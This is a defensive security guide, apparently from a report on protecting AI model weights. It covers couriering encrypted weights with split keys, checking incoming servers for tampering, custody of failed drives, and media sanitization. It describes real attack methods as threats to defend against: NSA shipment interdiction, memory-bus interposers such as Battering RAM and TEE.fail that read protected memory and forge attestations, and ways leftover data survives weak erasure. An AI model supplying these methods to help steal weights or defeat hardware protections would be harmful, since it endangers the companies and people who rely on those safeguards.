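The HSM at Site A generates a new key. Software inside the enclave encrypts the weights with this key and writes the result to a new self-encrypting drive, whose own encryption adds a second layer.

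The software then computes two hashes, and both approvers sign them. The first is a hash of the encrypted file, which lets staff at Site B check the drive before they have the key. The second is a hash of the original weights, for use after decryption. It should stay inside the two enclaves, because a thief could use it to confirm that a stolen file was genuine.

The person preparing the drive could hide other data on it. A four-terabyte drive holding a one-terabyte file has room for three more models of the same size. A second file encrypted with the thief's key would look just like the legitimate one, so a glance at the contents wouldn't reveal it. The second person should confirm that the drive contains the approved file and zeros everywhere else. This means reading the whole drive, which at 500 megabytes per second takes 33 minutes for one terabyte but more than two hours for four, so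 using a drive only slightly larger than the file saves time.

Even this check can miss data in spare flash cells that the drive hides from the computer. Using a new drive from a stock that no one can access alone reduces the chance that someone has already tampered with it.

#### Splitting the key

The HSM splits the key into two parts and deletes the original. A separate courier takes one part ahead to a custodian at Site B. The other part stays in the HSM at Site A until the drive has arrived and passed its checks. The couriers carrying the drive have neither part and can't get one, so bribing or threatening them on the road won't produce readable weights.

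Holding back one part of the key also lets the company respond if something goes wrong. If the couriers miss a scheduled call, staff at Site A delete their part immediately. Nobody can then rebuild the key, so a thief with the drive would have to find a flaw in the encryption. If the couriers only had a flat tire, the company loses a day and has to prepare another drive.

Because a false alarm does little harm, staff can follow a fixed rule instead of debating whether to raise the alarm. The UK tax officials who lost two discs in 2007 had no such option and kept waiting for the envelope to turn up. The company should still investigate every missed call, since an attacker might cause several missed calls to make staff impatient with the rule.

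#### Packing and escort

Two people read the serial number, seal the drive in a numbered bag, photograph the bag and sign the custody log. They send the photographs and numbers to Site B over the network. The couriers take no part in the sealing.

One accountable courier is enough for an encrypted drive whose key is kept elsewhere, but on a ten-hour trip a second courier can share the driving and make it harder to copy the drive secretly. If the weights were readable for any reason, the trip would need two couriers who both stay awake.

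The company will probably have to supply its own couriers, because the defense courier network serves a contractor only if the contractor's government contract provides for it. Employees with security clearances may still not be trained as couriers. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* mentions researchers with security clearances, but their role is to advise on AI safety, and they may not know what to do if a police officer wants to open the bag.

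Whether to add armed guards, as OpenAI or the laboratory did at Los Alamos, depends on the threat. If the weights are strongly encrypted, the company mostly loses a drive and a day's time in a robbery. Guards then mainly protect the couriers, who could still get hurt. But guards also attract attention, and an ordinary, unmarked car may be safer on a route that nobody knows in advance.

#### Arrival and release of the key

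At Site B, two people check the bag against the photographs. One of them should have no stake in when the model becomes available. The two then open the bag, compare the drive's serial number with the log, and connect the drive to an isolated computer that has no access to the enclave. That computer calculates the hash of the encrypted file, which takes another 33 minutes.

If the hash matches, the file is the one that left Site A. A match doesn't rule out copying, because reading a file leaves its hash unchanged. It also doesn't show that the drive's firmware is safe, so staff should keep the drive outside the enclave and move only the checked file across.

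Two people at Site A then approve the release of the second part of the key. They encrypt it so that only the HSM at Site B can read it, then send it over the network. The custodian at Site B enters the first part. The HSM combines the two parts, and the enclave decrypts the weights and checks them against the second hash.

Site A withholds the key until this point because recipients who already had it would be tempted to load the model first and look at a damaged seal later. The people at Site A can refuse to release the key until they have seen the inspection record and photographs of the bag as it arrived. They should look at the photographs themselves, because the recipients may be in a hurry.

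#### Accounting for every copy

By the end of the transfer, the company has made at least four new copies of the model. Staff can easily overlook the temporary ones because no one labels them.

| Copy | Readable without the trip's key? | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original at Site A | Yes, inside the enclave | Keep it, or erase it if the model is moving for good |
| Encrypted file on Site A's export computer | No | Erase it once the drive passes its check |
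| Encrypted file on the drive | No | Erase the drive or destroy it after Site B confirms receipt |
| Encrypted file on Site B's isolated computer | No | Erase it after decryption |
| New copy at Site B | Yes, inside the enclave | Add it to the central inventory |

The transfer should end with one more readable copy of the weights than before and no leftover encrypted copies. The list of copies to check should include any automatic backups made by either computer. Someone other than the packers and recipients should check the list, and the approval should stay open until every item has a result.

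Staff should also delete the trip's key and both of its parts as soon as Site B has decrypted the weights and stored them under its own key. Deleting the key makes any secret copy of the drive, such as one a courier made on the road, very hard to use. The key then has to stay secret for only about a day, which is much easier than protecting it for years.

Deleting a key helps only if nobody has copied it, and John Walker copied his keys before destroying them. An HSM makes copying much harder because no one ever sees the complete key. The part that traveled to Site B is the most exposed, but the custodian can't use it without the part in the HSM at Site A.

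Most of the remaining risk is at the start, when the export software encrypts the weights. If someone has altered that software to leak the key, a thief will still get the model even if every later step goes perfectly, and two people watching the computer wouldn't notice. The export software therefore deserves the same testing and signing that the SL5 draft requires for any other program in an enclave.

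### Networks and commercial storage boxes

The procedure would take about 13 hours, including packing and checks. It would use 48 hours of staff time if two people spend two hours at each end and two couriers drive there and back. A ten-gigabit link could send the same file in 13 minutes, with an automatic record of when it left and arrived.

Someone who taps the network cable gets an encrypted file, as does someone who copies the drive, which weakens interception as an argument against the network. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. But a flaw in the encryption could also expose the drive.

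The better argument for couriers is that they make theft harder for intruders who are already inside the enclave. A fast link lets intruders send data out quickly, at any hour and from any computer that can reach it. A drive leaves only when people physically carry it, so an intruder working over the network also has to recruit or deceive someone in the building. This advantage is worth having only if the company controls its removable drives well. If it handles them carelessly, couriers would add a second way to steal data without making the network route any safer.

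A company that isn't aiming for SL5 could keep a fast link unplugged and have two people connect it for each approved transfer. An intruder could then use the link for only 13 minutes per transfer instead of all year, but could still send a second model in that time if nobody monitors the volume of data. The SL5 draft wouldn't permit this arrangement between enclaves. For a company with an ordinary budget, it may still be better than couriers, because staff are more likely to follow a procedure that takes half an hour than one that takes all day.

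Cloud companies also lend customers rugged storage boxes for moving large data sets. The customer fills the box, an ordinary freight carrier collects it, and the cloud company loads the contents into its data center. Amazon's Snowball boxes encrypt everything on them and keep the keys in a separate online service. To unlock one, a customer needs both a file and a code, and Amazon advises keeping the two apart.

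This arrangement is like sending an encrypted drive with its key held elsewhere, except that no one escorts the box. It suits training data that a company could tolerate losing, and one large box could have held everything in the engineers' four suitcases. It is less suitable for weights, because the cloud company supplies the hardware and runs the key service, and the box has probably been to other customers' offices. An AI company would have to trust all of that equipment, or encrypt the weights itself before copying them to the box and keep the key from the cloud company.

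## Receiving, repairing and replacing servers and drives

A company can plan one drive's trip between sites in detail, but it can't do that for the thousands of new servers that arrive by ordinary freight or the broken parts that leave every day. New servers need careful tracking too, although staff may be lax about it because the hardware holds no weights yet. Someone who alters a server in transit can rely on the owner to bring it past the guards, install it and load a model onto it.

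### Shipments that the NSA opened

The US NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the agency's internal news site, describes the best-documented case of tampering in transit. Staff intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment, took the devices to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and put them back in transit. Once a device was running, its beacon contacted the agency over the internet.

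One beacon, in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, sent a signal back after several months. It gave the NSA unexpected access to the company's mobile phone network, and the agency began collecting call records automatically. According to the article, these interceptions were among the most productive operations of the agency's hacking unit.

The document became public in May 2014, along with photographs of staff opening a box from Cisco, a large network equipment maker. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that "we simply cannot operate this way" (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). SecurityWeek reported that Mark Chandler, the head of Cisco's legal department, said the company obeyed export laws and should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries.

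Cisco could do little about the equipment itself. It said in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document named no specific Cisco products, described no implant techniques and revealed no new flaws. It advised customers to secure their networks and watch for unexpected traffic. The advice was reasonable because a beacon has to send traffic eventually, and the owner may notice it.

By March 2015, Cisco was also offering to ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them, according to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). This helps only if the interceptors choose packages by address. Readers of Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) replied that an agency with access to Cisco's customer database could still find the shipments, and that a large load of network hardware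 arriving at an ordinary house would stand out.

An intruder can also alter hardware at the factory. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* reviews a 2018 Bloomberg story claiming that Chinese operatives had hidden chips on server boards made for Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the claim, and two of the story's named sources publicly doubted its conclusions. The Intercept noted that intercepting chosen shipments may be less risky for a spy agency than planting chips in bulk. For an AI company, an attack is therefore probably more likely during shipping than at the factory, and shipping is also easier for the company to control.

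A beacon would have trouble transmitting from a Weight Enclave, which has no outside connection, but an altered part could store data until someone carries the part out. If a network card with extra memory is built to fail at a set time, the company could send its own secrets out by returning the card to its supplier. Inspecting parts on arrival therefore also makes it safer to let them leave.

### Attacks through the memory slot

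Some companies hope the processor can protect data even on a machine they don't fully trust. Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the server, so even the server's administrator can't read it. The processor can also sign a statement of what hardware and software is running, called an attestation, which a remote user can check before sending secrets.

In 2025, two academic groups defeated these protections with a small circuit board called an interposer, which fits between a memory module and the rest of the server.

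| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Less than €50 | Less than $1,000 |
| Type of memory | DDR4, an older generation | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| Access needed | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Result | Reading and changing protected memory | Extracting secret keys and forging attestations |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, said that maintenance staff or a government could install the interposer, and that the attack leaves no trace. The interposer behaves normally during the server's startup checks and becomes malicious later "with just a flip of a switch", the researchers wrote on their website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A server that arrives with an interposer installed could therefore pass every automatic test that day.

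TEE.fail is harder to hide in a shipment because the attacker needs measuring equipment as well as the interposer, but it can do damage long after the equipment is gone. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues took a machine with current security updates and extracted the key its Intel processor uses to prove its identity. With that key, they could sign false statements on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential computing while running programs with no protection. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs largely from secondhand parts. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, which presumably leaves out the preparation.

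The manufacturers don't consider their products responsible for stopping these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned fix because physical attacks are outside the product's scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel (2025) pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer processors that gives more protection against Battering RAM, and advised users to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust. For TEE.fail, Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change existing processors' memory encryption through an update.

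*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that both attacks require physical access to the machine, so well-guarded data centers resist them better. Confidential computing is still useful against an intruder who has only network access. But an AI company can't use it to justify relaxing custody, because the protection depends on nobody having had a few minutes alone with the open server.

Chuang and colleagues suggest trusting only specific processors known to be in secure places. An AI company could use its receiving records to list these processors and accept attestations only from those on the list. A processor that leaves the site for repair, even briefly, should be removed from the list permanently, because someone could have copied its identity key.

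### From the loading dock to the cluster

A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight per server, needs 12,500 servers. If the site fills up over a year, about 34 servers arrive every day. Receiving staff need checks quick enough to apply to every server, with slower checks reserved for a few.

#### Matching numbers and inspecting seals

The manufacturer should send a signed list of serial numbers separately from the shipment. The list should cover the server, its main removable parts and the seal on each crate. At the dock, two people check the numbers on the crate seals and the server against the list. They can check the internal parts only once the machine is in a secure room.

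Staff also compare each seal with a photograph taken at the factory. The Los Alamos tests are a reason not to accept a server just because its seal looks intact, but a broken seal or an unexplained delay is a good reason to inspect that server more closely. Carriers should report the crate's location throughout the trip, so that staff can ask about any unexpected overnight stop.

#### Quarantine

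New servers then go to a locked room with no connection to the cluster. Staff give them no passwords, encryption keys or real data until they pass inspection. This limits the harm an altered machine can do and makes it easier to reject, because nobody has to remove it from a working cluster. If a seal looks wrong, staff leave the server off until an investigator has seen it, because starting it could erase evidence.

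#### Checking identity and firmware

Attestation lets staff check a server's identity and firmware without opening it. When the server starts, it hashes each piece of startup code before running it and adds the result to a running value in its TPM, the chip that stores its keys:

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(codeᵢ)).

Changing one piece of firmware changes the final value, just as changing one entry changes the final hash in a digital custody log. The buyer's computer sends the TPM a fresh random number, and the TPM signs that number and the final value together. The buyer checks the signature and the random number, then compares the final value with the one the manufacturer published for that firmware. An attacker can't replay an answer recorded before the tampering, because it would contain the wrong random number.

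A platform certificate extends the check to other parts. It is a signed list of the components the manufacturer installed, linked to the server's TPM. Software on the server lists the components it finds, and the buyer compares the two lists. Buyers can follow a system that NIST (2022) built and tested on equipment that included servers from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). In that system, manufacturers store information inside each device, and buyers validate it with commercial and open-source tools.

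NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) recommends automated testing of every device on delivery, if possible. The test checks that the TPM is active, that the certificate matches the components, and that Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, is on, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Recommends Running Automated Testing of New Devices*. The guide also recommends a contract clause under which a device that fails counts as defective and is returned. The clause settles in advance who pays for a rejected server. But a company that suspects tampering should examine the machine for evidence before returning it.

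Later NSA guidance suggests using TPMs to keep checking devices after installation. Every legitimate repair makes a server differ from its original certificate, so staff will need to keep the records current. Otherwise, hundreds of mismatches from ordinary repairs will hide real tampering.

#### Opening a sample

Attestation can't replace looking inside, but X-raying or dismantling 34 servers a day would be slow and could damage some of them. The usual compromise is to inspect a random sample. If k of N servers are altered and staff inspect n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

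1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table assumes a delivery of 1,000 servers and an inspection that never misses an alteration.

| Altered servers | Chance of finding one if staff inspect 50 | Chance if they inspect 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 50 | 93% | More than 99.9% |

Random sampling is a good way to detect a factory that alters one board in twenty, but it is likely to miss a single intercepted crate. Because the NSA picked out particular shipments, staff should inspect every suspicious server as well as the random sample. They should choose the sample after delivery, so that nobody at the supplier or carrier knows which machines will not be inspected.

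The buyer can make targeting harder by ordering identical servers in bulk and deciding by lottery, at the last moment, which ones will hold weights. An interceptor who alters one server then can't tell whether it will hold weights. This works better than a false address, because an intruder in the supplier's order system would find nothing showing which servers to target.

### What SR-9 and SR-10 require

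Two of NIST's security controls cover most of this work. SR-9 requires an organization to have a tamper protection program, and an enhancement, SR-9(1), extends the program from a product's design through its disposal. SR-10 requires inspections to detect tampering. The organization decides which components to inspect and whether to inspect them at random, on a schedule or when something looks wrong. NIST's examples of warning signs include a change in packaging or in the factory's location. SR-10 covers equipment that has left areas the organization controls, so a server coming back from repair needs inspection as much as a new one.

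Like MP-5, the control for moving storage media, these controls leave most of the details to the organization. The draft SL5 standard adds more specific expectations:

| Control | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|
| SR-9 | Tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, possibly including automatic erasure |
| SR-9(1) | Tamper protection by chip companies during design, manufacturing and integration |
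| SR-10 | Physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests |
| SR-5(2), on assessment before acceptance | Tests on a sample of accelerators |

The accelerator tests check that the server can't read memory it shouldn't, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how large the sample should be. They want buyers to write these features into contracts while a chip is still being designed, because inspecting it at the dock can't add protections it lacks.

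The periodic inspections guard against tampering by people who have access to the hardware after it arrives. A technician could add an interposer in the second year, after the server has passed its acceptance test.

### Tampering that attestation misses

Attestation covers only the code and parts the server measures. An interposer has no firmware for the TPM to hash and may not appear in the list of components. A part without its own cryptographic identity can report any serial number its firmware contains, so a well-made counterfeit can match the certificate.

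Signatures prove where firmware came from, but not that it is safe. A server would still pass as genuine if someone had altered a chip's design or added malicious code before the manufacturer signed the firmware. Since the TEE.fail attack, a valid signature may show only that the signer has a processor's key.

| Tampering | Serial number check | Seal inspection | Attestation | Opening or X-raying the server |
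|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server swapped for a copy | Only if the copy has a different number | Possible | Very likely to detect it | Possible |
| Firmware altered in transit | No | Possible | Yes, if the server measures that firmware | No |
| Interposer added in transit | No | Possible | No | Likely, if inspectors know what belongs there |
| Chip altered at the factory | No | No | No | Rarely |

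No single check covers every row, and the last row is nearly empty. Buying from several suppliers limits how many machines one corrupt factory can affect. The draft SL5 standard recommends this where the market allows it, but it is often not possible for accelerators.

The drives need similar attention. A security researcher told The Intercept that the only compromised firmware publicly found in real use was in hard drives, a case the security company Kaspersky reported in 2015. Such firmware survives erasing the drive or reinstalling the operating system. Chandramouli and Hibbard have added attacks on a storage system's underlying equipment to the threats in their NIST draft, which suggests that storage teams can no longer leave this problem to whoever buys the servers.

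### A drive fails

Suppose that monitoring software reports errors on a server's cache drive, a local drive that may hold copies of weights. The main danger is that people will assume a "failed" drive can't be read. A drive can produce enough errors to need replacing and still be almost entirely readable. Even a drive that no longer responds may have a broken controller but intact memory chips, which a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read.

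#### The ticket

The monitoring software opens a repair ticket with the server's location, the drive's slot and serial number, and the last confirmed state of its encryption lock. A technician shouldn't be able to open a ticket alone, because reporting a healthy drive as broken would be an easy way to get it out of the server. The second person checks the error record before agreeing that the drive must be removed.

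Staff have to check earlier records to find out whether a dead drive is locked, because it won't respond to any computer either way. They should also allow for NVIDIA's replacement procedure, which turns locking off. If a drive still works, they should erase it before removing it.

#### Removal and bagging

Two people go to the server. One reads the serial number from the drive as it comes out, and the other compares it with the ticket. The comparison also catches the ordinary mistake of pulling the drive next to the broken one.

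The two people handling the removed drive put it in a numbered tamper-evident bag on the spot, before anyone can swap it, then photograph the bag and sign the custody log. The replacement drive should come from stock that has already passed inspection, and its serial number goes on the same ticket as the removed drive.

Most data center drives slide out from the front while the server is running, but replacing a memory module or an accelerator requires opening the case, and someone could then add an interposer. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that accelerators hold the weights in readable form while a model is running, even with confidential computing on. Staff should therefore unload the model and disconnect the power before anyone opens the server, and a second person should watch until it is closed again.

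#### Locked storage

The bag goes into a locked container that one person can't open alone. The container can have a slot that accepts bags but doesn't let anyone reach in, so staff can add a drive at any hour without unlocking it.

Every day, somebody who didn't do the repairs compares three numbers:

closed tickets = new drives issued = bagged drives added.

If four new drives left the stockroom in a day but only three bags reached the container, one drive is missing, and only that day's repairs need investigating. The serial numbers have to match as well as the totals.

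The drive leaves the container either to be destroyed or to be returned to its manufacturer. The log entry stays open until somebody confirms which happened.

#### The visiting technician

Repairs often involve someone from the supplier, who may arrive with a replacement part and a laptop. A part brought in this way skips the checks at the loading dock, and staff have a reason to install it immediately because the repair is urgent. A memory module in a technician's bag is also the kind of part an attacker would want to alter.

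Keeping inspected spares on site avoids this. The technician installs a part from the company's own stock, and the new part joins the stock after inspection. The technician uses the site's laptop, so no diagnostic files leave with them. The escort that the SL5 draft requires has to know what the inside of the server should look like, or an extra circuit board will probably go unnoticed.

### When the manufacturer wants the drive back

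Under a standard warranty, the manufacturer often replaces a failed drive only if the customer returns the old one. The return lets the manufacturer find out why the drive failed and possibly reuse parts, and it stops customers from claiming free replacements for drives that still work.

This condition is hard to accept for a drive that may hold weights. The drive would travel by ordinary freight to a repair center that the AI company doesn't control, perhaps in another country. Staff there might run it to diagnose the fault, or repair it and give it to another customer. The AI company couldn't keep two people with the drive or confirm what happened to its contents.

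Server makers sell contracts that remove this conflict. Dell's is called Keep Your Hard Drive, and one of HPE's is called Defective Media Retention. The customer gets a replacement under warranty, keeps the failed drive and destroys it. A company should buy this coverage with the servers, because a technician with a failed drive and a return deadline is in a bad position to negotiate.

The company should also check how the contract defines a drive, because coverage for "hard drives" might not extend to a TPM, a management controller or a network card that holds keys or passwords. If it doesn't, the company should be ready to pay for the part and keep it.

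The drives in leased servers and rented data centers belong to someone else, who may expect every drive back at the end of the lease, working or not. Before an AI company loads any weights, it needs a lease that lets it destroy drives and forbids the owner's staff from replacing a drive without the company's involvement.

If the company keeps the drive, the manufacturer can't examine it and may take longer to discover a faulty batch. The company can send the drive's error counts and failure history instead, after checking that the files contain no user data. A drive that never held weights, such as one that failed during quarantine, can go back as usual.

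### How many drives fail

The site with 12,500 servers gives an idea of the scale. With ten drives in each, as in NVIDIA's DGX B300, it would have 125,000 drives, not counting shared storage. If 1 percent fail each year, staff replace

125,000 × 0.01 = 1,250 drives a year, or about 3.4 a day.

The numbers of accelerators and drives come from a current product, but the 1 percent rate is an assumption. Real rates depend on the model, its age and how heavily the site uses it. The number of replacements is proportional to the rate, so 0.5 percent would mean 1.7 replacements a day and 2 percent would mean 6.8.

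The failures also won't arrive evenly. If they are independent, a site that averages 3.4 a day will have eight or more on about nine days a year. A faulty batch could produce far more in a week. The locked container and the supply of bags should be large enough for a bad week, because drives that don't fit in the container tend to be left on a desk overnight.

Eight of the ten drives in each server are cache drives, so about 1,000 of the 1,250 failures would involve a drive that may hold weights. The earlier estimate was that about 22 such drives are enough, on average, to collect a whole model. At 2.7 failed cache drives a day, this site would produce 22 in about eight days. If the drives left the site unlocked, one dishonest person at a recycling company could collect the model in that time.

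Even if only one drive in 100 leaves with its lock off, the site releases 12 or 13 readable drives a year.

#### Different rules for different parts

Strict custody rules work better when staff use them only for the few parts that need them. A site of this size also replaces fans, cables, power supplies, memory modules and network cards. Two people who have sealed and signed for a hundred broken fans will stop reading the numbers, and the next part may be a boot drive that holds the keys to eight other drives.

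Two people should be present whenever a drive is removed, but its handling afterward can depend on its custody class. The table divides the 1,250 drives on the assumption that records confirm the lock on 95 percent of failed cache drives.

| Part that leaves a server | Expected number a year | Handling after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cache drive, confirmed locked, key elsewhere | 950 | Sealed bag, locked container, one accountable courier |
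| Cache drive with no confirmation | 50 | Two people whenever it is out of the container, until destruction |
| Boot drive that may hold keys | 250 | The same, in a separate container from the cache drives |
| Accelerator or ordinary memory module, an hour after losing power | Depends on its failure rate | Log entry; removal from the list of trusted devices if it has an identity |
| Fan, cable or power supply | Depends on its failure rate | Ordinary disposal, after someone looks in the box |

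This reduces the number of drives that need two people until they are destroyed from 1,250 a year to 300, or less than one a day. Boot drives are the largest remaining group. If the company encrypts them separately and keeps the drive keys on another server, most of them can move to the first row as well.

Better records reduce the number further. Somebody could have recorded the state of every unconfirmed cache drive while it was still working, so an automatic daily check of all 125,000 locks would do more for most of the drives that leave than a second courier would. The check has to report to someone outside the repair team, because a technician who wants a readable drive could turn off its lock in the morning and report the drive as broken in the afternoon.

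## How retired drives and servers are sanitized and destroyed

Failed drives and drives in a switched-off rack can still hold data. Sanitization makes that data infeasible to recover, either by erasing it or by physically destroying the media. The main US guide for ordinary organizations is NIST's SP 800-88. Its current version, Revision 2, is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (September 2025).

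### Clear, purge and destroy

SP 800-88 groups sanitization methods by the effort an attacker would need to recover the data.

| Method | How it works | Whom it should stop | Can someone reuse the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ordinary commands overwrite or reset the storage a user can reach | Someone reading the drive through its normal connector | Yes |
| Purge | Special commands or physical treatment remove data from the whole device | A laboratory with the most advanced techniques | Usually |
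| Destroy | Burning, melting or cutting into very small pieces | The same laboratory | No |

Clearing may be enough for a drive that moves between teams inside the same enclave, but it is too weak for a drive that held model weights and is leaving the building, because the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with access to a state's laboratories.

Revision 1 of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from 2014, gave instructions for particular kinds of device. Revision 2 drops nearly all of them and concentrates on running a sanitization program. According to NIST's announcement, organizations should instead follow IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard they have approved. This makes sense because drives changed a great deal in the eleven years between revisions.

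IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifies sanitization techniques for each kind of storage and connection (Hatfield, 2022, *IEEE 2883 Standard*). A company can therefore use SP 800-88 to decide that a drive needs purging, then look up the purge command for that type of drive in IEEE 2883. A companion standard (IEEE, 2025) gives advice on using these methods before reuse, resale or disposal.

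In the July 2025 public draft of Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard also advised against repeatedly overwriting hard drives, which they noted some organizations had done as many as 39 times. The extra passes add very little protection, so they recommended purging or destroying the drive instead.

### Why overwriting and degaussing fail on flash

Overwriting works reasonably well on a magnetic hard disk because new data usually goes where the old data was. On flash, new data usually goes somewhere else, and a solid-state drive also has more cells than a user can reach. The draft's example is a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash, of which 900 are available to the user. Overwriting all 900 may leave up to 124 gigabytes of old data, enough for about an eighth of a one-terabyte model. Reading the drive afterward wouldn't reveal the leftover data, because the user can read only the same 900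 gigabytes.

Drives also have dedicated sanitize commands that reach the hidden areas. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023) describes one that overwrites everything and another, block erase, that empties flash one block at a time. Overwriting a 30-terabyte hard disk at 250 megabytes per second would take 33 hours. Block erase is faster, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly. No command works on a drive that has stopped responding.

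A degausser applies a strong magnetic field that scrambles the data on magnetic disks and tape. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge in flash memory, so the field may wreck the drive's electronics but leave the data intact. This is worse than doing nothing, because staff will probably assume the dead drive has been erased.

Degaussing is also becoming less reliable for hard disks. Existing degaussers may be too weak to erase the magnetic materials in some newer disks, and hybrid drives also contain flash, which degaussing does not erase. Experts still disagree about how to classify degaussing. The July draft described it as a potential way to destroy a drive, but Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, quotes the final version as ruling that out. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues still listed its classification as an open question.

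### Cryptographic erase

Cryptographic erase sanitizes encrypted media by destroying every copy of the key. It usually takes a fraction of a second, because the drive erases only a 32-byte key instead of several terabytes of data. The encrypted data stays on the drive, so the method's security depends on the strength of the encryption.

Whether the data can still be recovered depends on which key is destroyed. Suppose a self-encrypting drive stores its media key, M, wrapped with a second key, K, and an administrator deletes K from the key server but forgets a backup. Anyone who finds the backup can unwrap M and read the data. If the drive instead erases every stored copy of M, wrapped or not, the backup of K is useless because there is nothing left to unwrap. A company should therefore delete K and also have the drive replace its media key.

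The draft of Revision 2 sets several conditions for using cryptographic erase:

- The drive encrypted the data from the beginning. If someone turned on encryption later, or nobody knows when it was turned on, unencrypted copies may remain.
- The owner can account for every copy of the key, including backups.
- The drive generated the key from good random numbers and uses strong encryption. Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under the government's standard.
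- The command erases every media key if the drive has more than one.

Buyers should also ask what happens when the flash cell holding the key is faulty. In the draft's sample manufacturer's statement, the drive tries to rewrite the faulty location, continues, and can still report success. An old copy of the key might survive in that location, although recovering it would take a capable laboratory.

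If these conditions hold, cryptographic erase is the most useful first step in retiring a drive because it can be done before anyone removes the drive from the server. A thief who takes the drive afterward gets only encrypted data. Without the erase, the drive stays readable until it is shredded.

### NSA rules for classified devices

The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) is much stricter. It covers devices that the agency and its contractors use, and it doesn't list cryptographic erase for any of them. By its definition, sanitization leaves a storage device inoperable, but in practice the manual exempts memory that loses its data without power.

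| Device | Methods in the manual |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss, then bend the disks inside; disintegrate in an approved machine; or burn above 670 °C |
| Heat-assisted hard disk, a newer high-capacity type | Burn above 670 °C |
| Hybrid drive | Disintegrate, burn above 670 °C, or separate the circuit board and treat each part by its own rule |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss, cut into pieces of about 2 mm, or burn above 650 °C |
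| Solid-state drive | Disintegrate in an approved machine, or burn above 500 °C |
| Ordinary computer memory | Remove all power, including batteries, for an hour |

The NSA's lists of approved equipment may allow other methods, and they also set the size of the pieces. SEM, which sells destruction machines, quotes the NSA's requirement in *Hard Drives vs. SSDs*: an approved disintegrator must reduce any solid-state device to pieces with edges no longer than two millimeters. The NSA tests each machine on a random assortment of the devices its maker claims it can handle (NSA, 2021).

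Flash drives must be shredded into such small pieces because they store data in compact chips. If a 3.84-terabyte cache drive has eight flash chips, each about 12 millimeters wide, each chip can hold 480 gigabytes, nearly half of a one-terabyte model. A shredder that leaves pieces two centimeters wide could let a chip through whole, and a laboratory might be able to solder it to a reader and copy its contents.

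Cutting to two millimeters makes this much harder, but not because each piece holds little data. If a square of silicon ten millimeters on a side stores 125 gigabytes, a two-millimeter square of it holds

125 × (2 × 2) ÷ (10 × 10) = 5 gigabytes.

The cut also severs the wiring that reads the cells, so a laboratory couldn't read the fragment by connecting it to a computer. It would have to measure the charge in individual cells and then work out which part of the file it had. Pieces of a hard disk can be larger because a degausser can erase the magnetic data before anyone bends or cuts the disks, while flash has no equivalent step.

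Many commercial shredders fall short of this. The draft of Revision 2 advised against shredding or pulverizing electronic storage unless it holds only the least sensitive data, because data density keeps increasing. It also warned that bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can leave parts that a laboratory could read.

Staff must also put each drive in the right machine. The NSA warns that hard disks and solid-state drives can look identical at first glance, so staff should look up the model number. A solid-state drive put through a degausser and a coarse shredder by mistake may come out with its chips intact.

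### Two people at the shredder

NIST's control MP-6(7) requires dual authorization for sanitizing whichever media an organization chooses. According to myctrl.tools' *MP-6(7) Dual Authorization*, sanitization should be impossible unless two technically qualified people carry it out. NIST's stated reasons include preventing mistakes and false claims that a device was sanitized, as when someone takes a drive home and signs for its destruction.

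The witness needs technical skill to catch mistakes such as degaussing a solid-state drive, which does not erase its data. An untrained witness would see that the drive no longer worked and sign, while a qualified one would stop the process.

Few organizations have to follow MP-6(7), the dual authorization control. Open Security Architecture lists three other MP-6 enhancements in NIST's baseline for high-impact systems, covering records, equipment tests and portable drives, but doesn't list dual authorization in any baseline. An AI company could meet the high baseline while letting one person destroy drives alone, so using MP-6(7) would be voluntary.

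The military's rules for destroying Top Secret documents and cryptographic keys have long required two people. The Air Force's check for leftover pieces of a key is also useful with a disintegrator, because a chip can get stuck behind the blades and fall out when someone cleans the machine a week later.

#### What a certificate proves

The draft of Revision 2 calls for a certificate for each sanitized device, though an organization may skip it for large numbers of devices with very low-sensitivity data. The certificate should record the device's manufacturer, model, serial number and type of storage, and the sanitization method, technique and tool. It should also name the person who checked the result, with the date, place and a signature. For devices that held weights, a company should add a second signature and the seal number from the custody log.

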